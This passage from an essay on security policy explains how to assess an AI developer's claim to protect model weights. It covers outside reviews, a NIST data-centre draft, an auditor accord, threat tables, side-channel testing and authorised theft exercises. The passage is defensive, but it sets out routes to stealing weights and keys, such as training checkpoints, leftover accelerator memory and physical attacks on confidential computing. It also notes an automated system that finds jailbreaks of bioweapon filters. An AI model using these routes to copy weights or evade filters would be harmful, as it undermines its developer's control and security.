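Few outsiders are required to check any of this. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its own policy, but the reviewer looks at procedure, "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A report must undergo outside review only if it covers a model that can automate AI research and contains significant redactions, or if the trust that oversees the company requests a review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the August 2026 report, says the trust had not requested one.

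Outside reviewers can still be useful when a company gives them access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw non-public material when it reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. Its published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A similar review of the pages in the same report where Anthropic described its notable security controls would be more relevant to theft.

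### A NIST draft and a deadline for auditors

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft numbered SP 800-239, write that AI data centres lack established security standards. As a step towards such standards, the draft describes threats and gives basic recommendations, but it has no levels or tests and mentions attackers only in general terms, such as industrial spies and state-sponsored groups. A developer that says it "follows SP 800-239" therefore tells a customer very little about which attackers it can stop.

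Side channels appear in three entries in the draft's list of threats. Two concern customers who share hardware. The third concerns the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators control a server remotely. Researchers have found that it can leak login details.

The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative. This division is reasonable, but the risk from leakage depends heavily on who can get near the equipment, and a developer could follow every recommendation in the draft without setting a limit on how close strangers can get.

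The draft also overstates what confidential computing can do. Guo and Tomlinson write that it "ensures that data remains encrypted and isolated from unauthorized access", including access by the data centre's operators. TEE.fail showed that this protection fails against an operator who can open the server. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026 and could add that exception to the final version.

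The wording matters because other organisations may copy it into contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the draft is voluntary for private companies but that earlier NIST publications have become requirements for government contractors.

Private auditors may be in place before any standard is final. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

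It is unclear what the auditors will examine. Stan (2026) is headlined *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, but the White House's own list assigns that monitoring to an internal team. The list has no separate entry for protecting weights, though "technical safety controls" might include it. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no fixed deadline.

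The order of the deadlines creates another difficulty, because each company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The auditor may then help write those standards, which could improve them but would also leave the auditor judging its own work. A customer who hears that a company "has an external auditor" should ask whether the contract covers theft of weights and who wrote the criteria.

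### Who might steal the weights, and from where

A hypothetical developer says "our weights are held at SL3". It owns one data centre and rents part of a hall in another, where other tenants also keep equipment. Forty of its engineers work directly with the weights.

The assessor's first job is to replace the number with a list of people and what each could reach.

| Attacker | Starting point | Time near the hardware |
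|---|---|---|
| Criminal group of ten, with $1 million | The internet, perhaps with a stolen login | None |
| Neighbour in the rented hall | Their own rack | Months |
| Data centre technician | The servers | Minutes at a time |
| Engineer | The weights, as part of the job | None needed |
| Courier or repair firm | A device before or after use | Days |

RAND's classes give the attacker's money, people and skill for each row. The developer then has to say how long the attacker has and what counts as success. "Stealing the weights" should include taking a smaller copy that still works, and probably taking a key when encrypted copies exist elsewhere.

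The developer may decide not to defend against someone on the list, as Anthropic did with sophisticated insiders. But if this developer left out its 40 engineers, it could no longer claim to meet RAND's goal for SL3.

The second job is to find every place where the weights or their keys exist in readable form. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management, which an assessor can search one by one. In the computing zone, weights sit in fast memory attached to the accelerators. If nobody clears an accelerator's memory after a task, the next customer may be able to read what remains.

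Training produces many more copies, because developers frequently save the model's state so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work. A 90-day run that saves a copy every six hours produces 360 copies. The 28 from the final week may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Guarding the finished file with an excellent key module protects very little if those 28 copies are on ordinary storage.

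Other copies may be with cloud partners or outside testers, or on failed drives waiting to go back to the manufacturer. Keys can be in the key management system, in its backups and in the memory of any server that has just decrypted something. Staff who compile this list from memory will probably miss some locations. Searching storage for very large files and asking someone to explain each one works better.

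### Pairing each route with a test

Next, the assessor lists each route to a readable copy or a key, the measure that should block it, and a test of that measure. The first four measures below are ASL-3 security controls that Anthropic planned in October 2024 and still publishes in a non-binding list (Anthropic, 2026). The tests are suggestions.

| Route | Measure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's stolen login | A colleague must approve access to weights | Give testers a working login and see how far they get |
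| A dishonest engineer | Temporary permissions and monitoring | Ask an engineer to try to copy a decoy, and time the response |
| An intruder looking for weights | Fake weights that raise an alarm | Open the fake file without warning the security team |
| A hidden listening device | Regular sweeps of the premises | Hide a harmless device before a sweep |
| A false proof of trustworthy hardware | A list of CPUs in known places | Request a key from a genuine CPU that isn't on the list |
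| Emissions from the key module | Shielding, or random values mixed into the computation | Laboratory measurement |
| A receiver outside the building | Distance and shielding | Measurement at the fence |

If the testers hide a device that transmits, finding it shows only that the sweep can detect transmitters. A recorder that stays silent until someone collects it is harder to find, so the testers should hide one of those too.

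Some rows will list a measure but no test. The assessor should write "untested" there and repeat that word in the final claim. The assessor should also look for any measure that appears in many rows. If approval by a colleague blocks five routes, one flaw in the approval software opens all five, so that software needs more testing than anything else in the table.

The assessor should enter inherited certificates in the same table, next to the rows they support, and record the exact version, expiry date and exclusions for each. For example, a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate supports the row about drilling into the key module, but if it lists non-invasive security and mitigation of other attacks as N/A, the row about emissions stays "untested".

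### Deciding where to measure leakage

A leakage test is worth its cost if an attacker on the list could take the measurements. Such an attacker might be able to get close to the device for long enough, time it from a network or a neighbouring program, or handle it before or after use.

In the example, the neighbour in the rented hall can spend months within a few metres of the key module, so the developer should have a laboratory measure both the module's emissions and its timing. At the owned site, no stranger gets near the module, so the main concerns are timing over the network and what an unsupervised technician could do. The engineers can already reach the weights, so they don't need to measure anything.

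Moving the key module out of the rented hall might cost less than testing it. But the servers there would still need keys to decrypt the weights they run, so the developer would also have to examine how the servers receive and hold those keys.

The number of evaluations depends on how many kinds of device there are. If 50,000 accelerators share one design and one version of firmware, a laboratory can evaluate a few samples. A new chip takes about three person-months to evaluate, so four kinds of device would take one specialist a year. This costs little compared with a data centre. Firmware updates add to the cost, but most need only a detection test.

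### Authorised theft exercises

In a theft exercise, testers try to steal something that looks like the weights. The safest target is a decoy file of random numbers, as large as the real model and stored and encrypted in the same way. The testers need written permission, agreed limits and a contact who can stop the exercise at any time.

Failed theft attempts are weaker evidence of security than they seem. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^10, which is still 5% when p is about 26%. Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a system whose weights would be stolen in one attempt out of four. Showing that p is below 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

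Few developers will pay for 59 full-scale exercises, so it makes more sense to use exercises to find weaknesses than to estimate a probability. Testers who start from the internet and fail at the first barrier learn nothing about the others, so some attempts should start with a stolen login, some with an engineer's normal access and some inside the building.

Automation may make the software part of this testing much cheaper. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for jailbreaks in its filters against biological weapons. In 24 comparisons with the best submission from human bounty hunters, the system won 23 and tied one. It took a day or two, while the bounty hunters took weeks to months. Getting past a filter is different from stealing a file, but similar tools could perhaps make dozens of theft attempts affordable. The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because one system tends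 to miss the same things each time. The system also couldn't do the physical parts of a test, such as carrying a receiver past a guard.

Exercises should also record how long staff take to notice a theft. If a cap lets 100 GB leave the site each day, stealing a one-terabyte model takes ten days, and staff who notice within three could still stop it. They would be too late to stop the theft of a usable copy a tenth of that size, which would take one day. Even a response within a minute would be too late to stop the theft of an encryption key. Staff would then have to replace the key and encrypt everything again, which wouldn't protect any copies the thief already had.

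### When the result expires

An assessment describes one version of a system that keeps changing. Guo and Tomlinson criticise traditional audits for relying on "point-in-time snapshots" and recommend automatic, continuous logging. This works well for permissions and software versions, but it can't replace a leakage measurement, because a server doesn't normally keep useful records of its own radio emissions. The logs can still show that somebody has changed the firmware on a key module, so that the developer knows to test it again.

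A claim therefore needs both an expiry date and a list of events that end it early. A year seems a sensible maximum, and six months would be better for a company that is adding sites quickly. The list should include at least these:

- new hardware or firmware in any device that holds a key
- a new site, cloud partner or group of staff with access
- a published attack on a component in the table
- a certificate that expires or moves to the historical list
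- a more capable model, which may attract stronger attackers
- a theft or an unexplained alarm

In its June 2026 proposals for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) counts unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". A theft should end a developer's existing claim to a security level, and so should a near miss. If testers get halfway to the weights in an exercise, one of the security measures has failed, even if another stopped them.

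Published attacks are the trigger developers are most likely to miss. Nobody sends an alert when a vendor decides an attack is out of scope, as AMD and Intel did with TEE.fail. Someone on the security team should be assigned to search for each component by name, perhaps once a month.

### What gets in the way

The developer can't publish everything. Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers about its defences, and a sentence such as "we have no protection against memory interposers" would reveal a weakness. The developer could list only the attackers and routes that its claim covers, and state that it covers nothing else. Readers would then know the claim's limits, but not whether the company has no defence against an unlisted route or has one it hasn't tested. Regulators and large customers could see the full table in confidence. The dates, the names of the testers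 and the sites covered reveal little and should be public.

Few organisations have people who understand AI infrastructure, people who can measure a chip's emissions and people who know how intelligence services operate, and assessing a developer's claim takes all three. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to have significant experience in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, which a good side-channel laboratory probably lacks. Anthropic can already give different sections of a report to different reviewers, so it could set a separate qualification for the section on security.

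Independence is harder to achieve in a small market. Anthropic rules out reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on it and similar companies. This is a good rule, but it could exclude a laboratory that specialised in AI accelerators, which might have only those companies as customers. An established smart-card laboratory would pass more easily, although it too would have reason to keep its vendors happy. Developers could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the assessor, which would at least stop a company from dropping a laboratory that reported unfavourable findings. Anthropic has said it will publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

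The strongest objection to this testing is that leakage is rare, while stolen passwords and dishonest staff are not. Testing for leakage also takes time that a security team could spend protecting logins. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 10% chance each year of losing its weights through stolen logins and a 0.5% chance of losing them through leakage. Halving the first risk would cut the total by about 5 percentage points, while eliminating the second would cut it by half a point. If the two projects cost the same, protecting logins should clearly come first.

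That is right for most developers today. Anthropic writes that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", and a company that hasn't dealt with dishonest engineers has little reason to start with a leaking chip. But leakage matters more as the other risks fall. Once the risk from logins is down to 1%, halving it again removes only half a percentage point, the same as eliminating the 0.5% risk from leakage. The leakage risk may also rise, because an intelligence service that can no longer use a stolen login will put more effort into the routes that remain. Leakage tests therefore matter most for developers that claim SL4 or above, and for any developer that keeps its keys where outsiders can get close to them.

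Some of the work is quick enough to do right away. Reading a certificate's exclusions takes minutes, searching for published attacks on a few components takes a day or two, and asking chip makers for leakage results takes almost no effort. None of this takes many hours away from work on login security.

### Rewriting "our weights are held at SL3"

After an assessment, the hypothetical developer could replace its sentence with something like this:

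> This claim covers the weights of Model M at the company's own data centre, every copy saved in the last month of training, and the keys that decrypt them. It covers attacks by a group of up to ten professionals with $1 million and six months, who start from the internet or with one stolen login, and by a single employee or contractor who misuses normal access. Between August and November 2026, outside testers made six attempts as each kind of attacker. None of them got a decoy file out of the site, and staff noticed every attempt within nine hours. No more than 100 GB can leave the site in a day. A laboratory took 1.3 million measurements of the key module (firmware 4.2) with a probe against the casing. The test had a 95% chance of finding a leak of size 0.01 and found none. The module's FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate gives no evidence about leakage. The claim covers no other site, attacker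 or route, which excludes the rented data centre, intelligence services, employees who work together, and anyone who opens a server unsupervised. Nobody has tested the accelerators for leakage. The claim expires on 30 November 2027, or as soon as the company changes the key module's firmware, adds a site, or learns of a new attack on a listed component.

Readers can now check the claim. At 100 GB a day, a thief would have taken about 38 GB in the nine hours before staff noticed, less than the 100 GB that might make a usable copy of a one-terabyte model. Six failed attempts by each kind of attacker are weak evidence, because the true success rate could still be as high as 39%. The leakage result is stronger evidence, but it covers only one module running one firmware version.

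The original sentence was also too broad, because "our weights" included the copies in the rented hall, which the assessment doesn't cover. A customer whose requests run on servers there would want to know that. Even at the owned site, a strict reader might refuse to call the security SL3, because RAND expects SL3 to stop insiders, and an insider might well open a server while nobody is watching. The company could fix this by preventing anyone from opening a server alone, testing the arrangement and removing the exclusion.

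The developer's marketing department will probably prefer the short claim, "SL3", but a customer who asks for the long one every year can compare the exclusions. If next year's claim covers the rented hall and the accelerators, the developer has made progress that "SL3" alone would not show.
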